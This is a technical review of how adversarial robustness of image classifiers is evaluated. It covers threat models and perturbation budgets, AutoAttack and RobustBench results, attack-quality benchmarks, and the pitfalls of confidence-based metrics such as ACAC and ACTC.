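A success rate depends on the norm, the budget ε and the attack at least as much as on the classifier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 network at two L∞ budgets, and its robust accuracy was 48.0% at 4/255 but 9.9% at 8/255. Another of their networks had a robust accuracy of 89.5% under one version of PGD and 0% under a different version, both at 8/255. The norm can matter just as much. Scionis and colleagues tested a network whose robust accuracy was 66.7% when no colour value could change by more than 8/255, and 7.8% when the sizes of all the changes could add up to 12. (That sum is the L1 norm.)

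Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, with the norm and ε among the capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute that claim.

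### What a failed attack leaves open

Finding an adversarial example within the budget proves that the image is vulnerable, but an attack can fail to find one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the measured attack success rate is a lower bound.

The bound can be very loose. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest signals in a layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein measured 18.5% in 2020. Changing only the attack, to 30 restarts of one method and one restart of another, lowered this to 7.4%, the figure now listed in the public ranking RobustBench.

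A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, for each image, that no change within ε can alter the label. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network for which such proofs cover 32.24% of the test images, while its robust accuracy under attack is 32.64%. The true value must lie in the 0.4 points between them. This certainty came with a low clean accuracy of 44.73%. According to Carlini and colleagues, such proofs cover only the images examined and usually work only for networks designed with them in mind. Most classifiers therefore have only an upper bound.

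### Robust accuracy as a curve

Robust accuracy falls as ε grows, so a figure for one budget is a single point on a curve. Let $d^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel the image $x$, with $d^*(x) = 0$ if it already mislabels the original. Scionis and colleagues define the robustness-perturbation curve as the share of images for which this distance exceeds the budget:

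$$\rho^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[d^*(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the curve of accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy, and it never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows. Evaluators can rarely compute $d^*(x)$, the size of the smallest adversarial change to $x$, exactly for a neural network, so they use $d(x)$, the size of the smallest one their attack has found. Because $d(x)$ is never smaller than $d^*(x)$, the measured curve $\rho(\varepsilon)$ lies on or above the true one.

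A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool returns one distance per image, so a single run gives the whole curve. The evaluator sorts the distances and counts how many exceed each budget. Suppose an attack on ten images finds distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255. The zero belongs to an image that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

| Budget ε (in units of 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
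|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy ρ(ε) | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 22% | 33% | 56% | 89% | 100% |

From this one run, a researcher could truthfully report a success rate of 22% or of 89%.

PGD uses a fixed budget, so each run gives only one point on the curve. An evaluator can trace the curve by repeating the attack at many budgets. Carlini and colleagues suggest a more efficient way, a binary search on each image for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds.

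An attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed on every image, whatever the classifier, because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. A success rate below 100% means that the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend judging unbounded attacks by distortion, meaning the mean or median distance to an adversarial example. For the nine initially correct images above, the median is 6/255 and the mean is 8.1/255. An evaluator can also choose a threshold afterwards and count every larger distance as a failure, provided they state the threshold.

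The area under the whole curve equals the mean distance over all images, because each image adds $1/N$ to the curve's height at every budget below its distance. In the example, the mean is 7.3/255, counting the misclassified image's distance as zero.

### Several attacks, scored image by image

An evaluator with several attacks should count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. For a set of attacks $A$ that includes leaving the image alone, robust accuracy is then

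$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces. The minimum is inside the sum, so a different attack can be responsible for each error. Carlini and colleagues prefer this to reporting the single most effective attack, although they say the two figures are often close in practice.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, applies this rule to four attacks whose settings never change:

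- APGD with the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and pauses at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if progress has stalled at the current step size, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far.
- Targeted APGD aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. It uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which does not depend on the scale of the logits.
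- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) is a minimum-norm attack aimed at the same number of classes.
- Square Attack is a score-based attack that makes random changes. It has 5,000 queries per image.

The three gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run. Croce and Hein chose different kinds of attack because each can fail badly on some networks. Across their deterministic models, the cross-entropy version of APGD left robust accuracy up to 89 percentage points higher than the most effective attack did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and less than 12 for targeted APGD.

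Their results for k-Winners-Take-All show what the scoring rule does.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| Worst case for each image | 18.50% |
| Average of the four attacks | 43.01% |

The average is more than twice the worst-case figure. FAB fooled the network on no extra images, yet including it raises the average from 30.9% to 43.0%. Scoring defences by averages would therefore let anyone improve a result by adding useless attacks, whereas adding an attack can never raise the worst-case figure.

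DEEPSEC, the comparison of attacks and defences discussed earlier, ranked defences by their average performance over attacks. Carlini objected that attackers choose the attack that works. DEEPSEC also averaged over threat models. Its average of 60% for a defence would describe an attacker, unlike any real one, who picks an L∞ attack half the time, an L2 attack 45% of the time and an L0 attack 5% of the time, then chooses a random attack of that type and fails in 60% of cases.

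### The 2020 re-evaluation and the ranking since

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8, and one MNIST classifier fell from 64.25% to zero. For the other deterministic model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from PGD with 180 restarts, an evaluation that needs far more computation.

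The re-evaluation also changed which defences looked best. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several later defences that had reported much higher figures ended up below it, including one that fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has established, which is not always the figure from AutoAttack. The entries below are for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

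| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place, MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Third place (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The networks in first and third place come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Of the images each network classifies correctly before the attack, AutoAttack succeeds on 21.3% for the first-place network and 100% for the undefended one.

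MeanSparse would rank first if entries were scored only on AutoAttack. It is an addition to Bartoldson and colleagues' network that suppresses small variations in the signals between layers. Its score fell by 2.2 points when evaluators ran APGD with BPDA, which replaces a component's unhelpful gradient with that of a smoother approximation. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked it with adversarial images generated using the network it was built from. AutoAttack's figures are therefore upper bounds too, and they are least reliable for defences with unusual components.

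Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 network because it ranks networks by AutoAttack score alone. His survey of 186 RobustBench models, published in July 2026, has no entry later than 2024 for this budget, so the top score has not changed in about two years. The average for the 98 models is 53.4%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also places Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. Its tests left out FAB, used a quarter of the test images, and gave accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's.

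On CIFAR-100, a 2023 network ranks first on RobustBench with 42.66%. In Bunzel's survey, the 30 ImageNet models average 46.7% and the 38 CIFAR-100 models average 32.1%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes to CIFAR-100's 100, but its perturbation budget is 4/255 instead of 8/255, so we can't tell from these averages which task is easier to defend.

### Scoring the attacks themselves

A high robust accuracy can come from a good defence or a poor attack, so it helps to know how good the attack is. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure this and used it to compare 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Every attack had the same limit on queries, where a query is either a forward pass through the network to compute scores or a backward pass to compute gradients. AttackBench also kept the best adversarial image found during a run, whereas many software libraries return the last one.

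The comparison needs a reference. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any of the attacks found, and the curve built from these distances is the attack frontier. No attack in the pool can have a lower curve. An attack's optimality score on one network, in the notation of Scionis and colleagues, is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area under the attack's curve}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area under the frontier}}$$

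where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas stop there. The product $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area that would remain if no attack had any effect. The score is thus the area the attack removes, as a share of what the frontier removes.

If the ten distances in the earlier example form the frontier, $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 20, the area with no effective attack is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the area under the frontier is 7.3. A weaker attack that needs changes 1.5 times as large on every image would have an area of 9.7 under its curve up to $\varepsilon_{\min}$. Its score would be (18 − 9.7)/(18 − 7.3) = 8.3/10.7, or about 78%. At a budget of 8/255, it would give a robust accuracy of 50%, compared with 40% for the frontier.

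Averaging the score over networks gives a global ranking, in which a small group of attacks that includes APGD consistently did best. But the same attack's score could vary widely between implementations. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the software library AdvLib and 26% in the library ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A researcher who ran the ART version would have overstated the classifier's robustness despite correctly reporting that the attack was APGD.

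In 2019, DEEPSEC also reported lower success rates than others obtained with the same attacks. It gave FGSM a success rate of 30.4% on an MNIST network at an L∞ budget of 0.3, but Carlini's own implementation succeeded 66% of the time on the same network. For JSMA, an attack that alters a few chosen pixels, DEEPSEC reported 76%, while an existing public implementation reached 95%. It reported 82.4% for PGD, while the original work on PGD had reported 100%.

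Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The FGSM formula contains no random choices, so the variation must come from another part of the procedure. It is much larger than the sampling error discussed in the previous section, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points for a rate of about 30% on 1,000 images.

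DEEPSEC published results without any measure of this variance. If two attacks each have a standard deviation of 6.8 points and an evaluator runs each once, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $6.8\sqrt{2}$, or 9.6 points. Gaps of up to about 19 points could be due to chance. But variance does not explain the gap between DEEPSEC's FGSM and Carlini's version, because 66% is nearly five standard deviations above the average of the 16 runs.

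Simple checks can expose many faulty attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend confirming that

- an iterated attack succeeds at least as often as a single step,
- a larger budget never lowers the success rate,
- white-box attacks do better than black-box ones, and
- doubling the number of steps makes no difference.

Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. A larger budget should never lower an attack's success rate, because the attacker can still submit the same images as before. DEEPSEC failed this check, since one of its tables reported a lower success rate on MNIST with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. An evaluation that passes every check can still be wrong, and Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list of checks as a recipe.

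### Rankings that change with ε

Even with perfect attacks, a ranking at one budget can mislead, because two networks' curves of robust accuracy against budget can cross. Scionis and colleagues give the example of two CIFAR-10 networks under L2 attacks, one trained only against L∞ attacks and the other against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. At RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5, the first had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and the second 58.9%, but at larger budgets the second had the higher robust accuracy.

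Such changes were common when they ranked defences by AutoAttack at ten budgets. Of 20 CIFAR-10 defences under L2 attacks, 17 moved at least five places somewhere in the range. All ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places under L∞ attacks. Some of this movement is probably unimportant. Near a budget of zero the ranking reflects clean accuracy, and at very large budgets every network's accuracy is close to zero, so small differences on 1,000 test images can change the order. The crossing in the example is more serious, because an 11-point lead disappeared.

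To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with a defence frontier, which they build from the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieves on each image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a defence's curve divided by the area under this frontier. Since each area equals an average distance, the DOI is the defence's average distance as a share of the frontier's. The two networks in the example have almost the same L2 score, 59.5% and 60.4%.

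The index removes the need to choose ε, but it still depends on the choice of norm. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest DOI under L∞ attacks came 13th of 20 under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. The index is also a poor guide to robustness at a particular budget. A user who expects only small perturbations should choose the network with the 70.3%, regardless of the results at larger budgets.

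The distances used to calculate the index come from ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. A program built the ensembles step by step on 17 networks. At each step it added the attack, or the extra queries for an attack, that most improved the average optimality score per query. It saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 networks not used to build them. The results with 12,000 queries were as follows.

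| Norm | Networks with an optimality score at least as high as AutoAttack's | Networks with robust accuracy at least as low at the standard ε | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new ensembles have a clear advantage under L2 attacks. At the standard L∞ budget, which most published results use, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger, and it needed at most about 6,700 queries per image on these networks. The comparison of optimality scores may also slightly understate AutoAttack's strength. AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the real curve falls below these lines, the attack looks weaker than it is.

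Extra queries can only lower a measured curve, so a test with few queries is sometimes enough to reject a defence. If a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the candidate would also do worse if both were tested with 12,000. This does not prove that the candidate is actually less robust, since the established defence's curve is also an upper bound.

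The ensembles contain only white-box attacks that follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles therefore cannot fairly evaluate defences that obscure their gradients or contain components without usable gradients. AutoAttack has an advantage against such defences because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

### Whether the altered image keeps its label

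Every rate so far depends on the assumption that the altered picture still matches its label. If the budget is too large, that assumption fails, and the classifier's new answer may be correct.

At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same grey square, because every colour value lies between 0 and 1 and can be moved to 0.5. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so a higher reported accuracy means that the attack was too weak. A smaller budget ε can also make errors unavoidable. If two images with different labels are no more than 2ε apart in L∞ distance, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it cannot be robust on both originals.

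DEEPSEC used L∞ budgets as high as 0.6. Carlini points out that this is enough to change any image past grey into a faint version of any other image. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual budget. The amount of noise that makes an image unrecognisable depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues say that people can often still read MNIST digits after noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

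Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence that a budget of 8/255, which is far below these values and which most researchers treat as safe, can still change an image so much that its label no longer fits. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the computing power used. The predicted accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. They also showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the images no longer matched their labels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also attributes the plateau partly to invalid images that fool people.

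The human study was small, so 90% is a rough figure. If it is about right, the leading network's 73.7% is about 16 points short of what is achievable, not 26, and some of the attack's successes are images on which the network's new answer is as defensible as the original label. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and some are hard to recognise even before an attack, so the achievable figure could well be different for larger photographs.

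Researchers more often check for visible damage with a formula that compares the two images. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, applied three such measures to medical images, including chest X-rays and tissue slides. The measures were the L2 norm; the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the average squared change grows; and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. They combined four datasets, seven networks, seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 into 3,500 test configurations.

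Success rate had almost no correlation with SSIM, PSNR or L2. For the three of the seven that used transformer networks, the correlations were 0.05, −0.03 and 0.01, respectively. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate alone does not adequately measure robustness and that evaluators should also report image quality.

The recommendation is sensible, but these correlations support it only weakly. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, with no further training on medical images, and counted every misclassified image as a success for the attack. Such networks would probably mislabel most tissue slides even without an attack. White-box success rates for the transformers were at least 99.5% on every dataset, so they could hardly rise as the damage to the image increased. The strong agreement among the image measures also comes partly from how the measures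 are defined. For images of one size, PSNR is calculated from the same squared changes as the L2 norm, so the two must rank images in opposite orders, and the reported rank correlation between them is −1.

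## Measuring how far confidence falls or moves

Reporting confidence alongside the error rate distinguishes attacks that only just change the label from attacks that make the classifier highly confident in the wrong one. The table below includes the two networks described earlier, which Goodfellow and colleagues tested with FGSM on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and adds a network with adversarial training. The deeper of the first two is a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

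| Classifier | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the average confidence that a classifier places in a wrong answer, counting right answers as zero. The products are 79%, 87% and 15%. By this measure, the undefended maxout network does worse than the one-layer classifier, although it makes fewer errors.

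Adversarial training removed four-fifths of the maxout network's errors, but the network was still highly confident in those that remained. Its average confidence of 81.4% covers only the images it misclassified, about 1,790 of the 10,000 in the test set, while the undefended network's average covers about 8,940. Because the two averages cover different sets of images, the 16-point gap between them does not measure how much confidence fell on any one image. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. Under FGSM, these networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, with average confidence of 97.3% and 97.8%, so training with noise hardly changed either measure.

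### Six measures

Let $p_k(x)$ be the classifier's confidence in class $k$, $y$ the true class, $\hat y'$ the predicted label of the attacked image $x'$, and $m$ the logit margin.

| Measure | Value for one image | Usual average |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence drop | $p_y(x) - p_y(x')$ | all images or successes |
| Fall in top confidence | $\max_k p_k(x) - \max_k p_k(x')$ | all images |
| ACAC, confidence of the adversarial class | $p_{\hat y'}(x')$ | successes |
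| ACTC, confidence of the true class | $p_y(x')$ | successes |
| Noise tolerance | $p_{\hat y'}(x') - \max_{k \neq \hat y'} p_k(x')$ | successes |
| Fall in logit margin | $m(x) - m(x')$ | all images |

DEEPSEC, which Ling, Ji and colleagues published in 2019, includes ACAC, ACTC and noise tolerance among its measures. Noise tolerance is the gap between the two highest class probabilities. On a misclassified image, the second most probable class has at least as much probability as the true class, so noise tolerance cannot exceed ACAC minus ACTC. It equals that difference when the true class ranks second on every image.

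These three measures cannot show a fall in confidence because they do not use the original image. MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations*, the documentation of a current testing toolkit, describes a function for each measure that uses the true labels and the probabilities for the attacked images, but not the probabilities for the originals. An image whose true-class confidence began at 99% can therefore contribute the same amount to ACTC as one that began at 40%. *CANARY*, a testing platform from 2023, measures the change itself, using the average increase in adversarial-class confidence and the average reduction in true-class confidence.

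Probabilities are enough to compute a logit margin, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_i - z_j = \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

### Five images worked through

Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly, and an attack then succeeds on images 1, 2 and 5 but fails on images 3 and 4. The margins in the table are calculated on the assumption that one other class holds all the remaining probability for every image before the attack, and for images 3 and 4 after it.

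| Image | True-class confidence | Drop | Top confidence after | Logit margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 → 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 4.6 → −3.9 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.95 → 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.9 → −0.3 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.2 → 0.4 | right |
| 4 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 1.4 → 1.3 | right |
| 5 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.4 → −1.9 | wrong |

The attack success rate is 60%. The confidence measures are:

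| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean drop, all images | (0.97 + 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.50) / 5 | 0.47 |
| Mean drop, successes | (0.97 + 0.55 + 0.50) / 3 | 0.67 |
| Fall in mean top confidence | 0.848 − 0.716 | 0.13 |
| ACAC | (0.95 + 0.55 + 0.70) / 3 | 0.73 |
| ACTC | (0.02 + 0.40 + 0.10) / 3 | 0.17 |
| Noise tolerance, if the true class comes second | 0.73 − 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Mean fall in logit margin | 16.0 / 5 | 3.2 |

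A paper could truthfully report that this attack lowers the classifier's confidence by 67, 47 or 13 points. The 13-point figure is so small because it measures the drop in top confidence, which belongs to a different class whenever the attack succeeds. On image 5, top confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.70 even though the classifier loses most of its confidence in the correct class.

Images 2 and 5 have similar drops in confidence, 0.55 and 0.50, but image 2 is only just misclassified, with a logit margin of −0.3, while image 5 is well past the boundary at −1.9. The logit margin also shows changes that hardly affect the softmax confidence. If an attack cuts the margin from 20 to 10 in a two-class problem, true-class confidence falls by less than 0.005 percentage points. But logits have no fixed scale, so a fall of 3.2 on one network is not comparable with the same fall on another.

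### Averaging over successes only

An attack can improve while its ACAC and ACTC get worse. Suppose a stronger version of the attack leaves four of the images as they are in the table but makes the classifier mislabel image 3, with confidence 0.52 in the wrong class and 0.45 in the true one.

| | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 60% | 80% |
| ACAC | 0.73 | 0.68 |
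| ACTC | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Mean drop, successes | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mean drop, all images | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The stronger attack does at least as much damage to every image, yet every average over successes makes it look weaker because of a selection effect. The images that only a stronger attack can flip are often ones it barely flips, and including them shifts the average. A weak attack that fools the classifier on only one easy image can have an average confidence in the adversarial class (ACAC) of 0.99.

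The same effect complicates comparisons between classifiers, as with the two maxout networks. A defence that prevents only the marginal errors will raise ACAC, because the confident errors remain. Averaging the drop in confidence over all images avoids this problem, as does comparing two attacks only on images where both succeed. However, the average over all images mixes large drops on successes with small ones on failures. In the original example, the drop averages 0.67 for successes and 0.16 for failures, so the overall mean of 0.47 is typical of neither group.

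The MindSpore documentation averages perturbation size over successful examples but doesn't specify which images to use for ACAC or ACTC. In its three-image illustration, where one attack fails, ACAC is 0.85 over the two successes, while the average top confidence over all three images is 0.77.

### What recent image studies mean by a loss of confidence

Image studies from 2025 and 2026 use "confidence" for at least four different quantities, and several of them never use the true label.

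The change in top confidence can understate how far confidence in the original label fell. In an example from *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a network labels an MNIST digit "7" with a confidence of 0.9986. After FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, it labels the digit "1" with a confidence of 0.7069. Top confidence fell by 0.29, but the two figures are for different classes. After the attack, the other nine digits share the remaining 0.2931 of the probability, so confidence in "7" fell by at least 0.705.

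*Exploring Secure Machine Learning Through Payload Injection and FGSM Attacks on ResNet-50* (2025) also appears to measure confidence in the predicted class, since it reports that confidence rose in 93.33% of cases after FGSM and interprets this as greater confidence in wrong predictions. But accuracy under the attack was 53.33%, so the network classified at least 46.7% of the images correctly and with more confidence than before. If it had also classified those images correctly before the attack, the attack raised its confidence in the true class, which an untargeted attack is meant to lower. Separate averages for right and wrong predictions would have shown this.

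*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), which mostly uses CIFAR-10, defines confidence as the probability given to the correct label. The confidence drop measures how far this true-class confidence falls.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the clearest set of definitions, although it studies ablation (removing features inside the network) rather than attacks on the image. It separately measures the drops in the true class's logit, the logit margin, true-class confidence, and confidence in the class the network originally predicted, and it reports how often the predicted label changes. Confidence in the originally predicted class is useful because it needs no true label and still follows one class throughout. It equals true-class confidence when the original prediction is correct.

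*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) generates images that mean nothing to a person but that a classifier assigns to a chosen class. Its own method starts from a blank canvas, so there is no true class in which confidence could fall. The paper instead reports the median confidence in the target class over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including targets the attack failed to reach, which ACAC would leave out. In a test of an older method on a ResNet-50 network retrained to recognise such images, the attack succeeded for 35.4% of the targets, but the median confidence was 2.6% because most attempts failed.

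In *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025) sort the softmax outputs by size, measure how dispersed they are, and propose the result as a live warning sign for systems that have no true labels to check against. Sorting discards the class names, so any measure based on the sorted values stays the same if an attack turns 90% cat and 10% fox into 10% cat and 90% fox.

Top confidence can be a misleading sign of an attack, because attacked images can receive higher top confidence than clean ones. The clearest example is in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), which tested 14 models under PGD. It measured how well top confidence separates clean images from attacked ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen clean image has higher top confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one. A score of 0.5 is chance. The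 scores were 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the attacked image had the higher top confidence in almost 98% of pairs.

### Near misses

A success count treats images 3 and 4 in the example alike, since both are still classified correctly after the attack. Their remaining margins, 0.4 and 1.3, show that image 3 is much closer to an error and would probably be misclassified first if the attack had a slightly larger budget or a few more steps. The remaining margin shows how close an image is to an error better than the drop in confidence does. An image whose true-class confidence falls from 0.55 to 0.52 has a drop of only 0.03, but it is close to an error because its remaining margin in a two-class problem is only 0.08.

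The predicted label must be right if true-class confidence is above 50% and wrong if it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Between those values, whether the label is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With 1,000 classes, this uncertain range runs from 0.1% to 50%, and the network can choose a class with low confidence. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests on the network AlexNet, the median confidence in the target was 25.9%, but the network chose the target in 65.4% of cases. The probability margin, which is true-class confidence minus the largest other probability, avoids this ambiguity because it is negative whenever the label is wrong.

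Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) combine the probability margin with a robustness curve in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*. For each perturbation size up to a limit, they look for the lowest margin an attack can produce and replace negative values with zero. They then calculate the area under the resulting curve, which they call the adversarial hypervolume.

Suppose two images both have margins of zero at a perturbation size of 8. At sizes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, one image's lowest margins are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the other's are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. If we join each image's points with straight lines and divide the area underneath by 8, we get average margins of 0.275 and 0.5. Robust accuracy at size 8 would not distinguish the two images, but the area shows that the second image's margin fell more slowly.

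The measure is intended for comparing weak defences, such as JPEG compression of the input, whose robust accuracies are often all so low that they are hard to tell apart. Replacing negative margins with zero also prevents the score from depending on how far an attack continues past the boundary. A weak attack will make the area too large, just as it makes robust accuracy too high.

### Whether a confident error is a stable one

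The name "noise tolerance" comes from the idea that an error should persist through blurring, compression or other small changes to the image if the wrong class leads by a wide margin. Such changes undo some errors. In *Evasion Attacks*, reducing the number of grey levels in MNIST images attacked with PGD raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%, so at least a fifth of the errors disappeared.

A lead in probability is not a distance in the image, though. If the logit margin behaves like a linear function near the attacked image, the L2 distance back to the boundary is

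$$\frac{|m(x')|}{\|\nabla_x m(x')\|_2}$$

which is the same reasoning DeepFool uses to reach the boundary in the first place. The numerator is the lead, and the denominator is how steeply the lead changes as the image changes. A lead of 2 with a slope of 1 puts the boundary 2 units away. A lead of 10 with a slope of 20 puts it only half a unit away, although the confidence is much higher. Gradient attacks look for steep directions, so large leads and steep slopes may often occur together. DEEPSEC's measure contains only the lead, and in the form of probabilities.

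The experiments are consistent with this. In Kurakin and colleagues' printing test, described earlier, selecting digital errors with at least 80% confidence left fewer errors in the photographs for at least one attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* compared top confidence with a score for how consistent the classifier's decision remains when the image is perturbed again. Clean images had the more consistent decisions in 83% of pairs at 2/255, 80% at 4/255 and 73% at 8/255, even though the attacked images had the higher confidence in most pairs at each budget. High confidence therefore does not indicate the same stability on an attacked image as on a clean one. The fall from 83% to 73% suggests that errors become more stable as the budget grows. These attacks did not try to evade the consistency score, and an attacker who knew about it might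 do better.

An evaluator who cares about stability can measure it directly by blurring or compressing the attacked images and counting the errors that survive.

### DEEPSEC's table and the stopping rule

For its CIFAR-10 comparison, DEEPSEC started with 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly. Three of its results have the same success rate but very different confidence.

| Attack | Success rate | ACAC |
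|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (L2), κ = 0 | 100% | 0.393 |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.516 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2), κ = 20 | 100% | 1.000 |

Almost all of the range in ACAC, from 0.393 to 1.000, comes from where each attack stops. It can't reflect differences in the classifier's fragility, because the classifier is the same in every row. DeepFool leaves the two leading classes nearly tied, so its ACAC is close to one half. The Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 has an ACAC of only 0.393. The runner-up can't have more probability than the winner, so the other eight classes must have held at least 21% on average. A plausible reason is that the attack aims at a chosen class and can pass through regions where several classes have similar scores.

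The 1.000 at κ = 20 is a matter of arithmetic. If one logit leads each of the nine others by at least 20, its softmax probability is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-20}} \approx 0.99999998$$

whatever the network or the image. Even κ = 5 guarantees 94.3% with ten classes. An attack that reaches its κ therefore has an ACAC close to the value that the experimenter chose in advance. The price was a larger distortion of the images, which DEEPSEC also recorded, and ACAC without that distortion is only half of the result.

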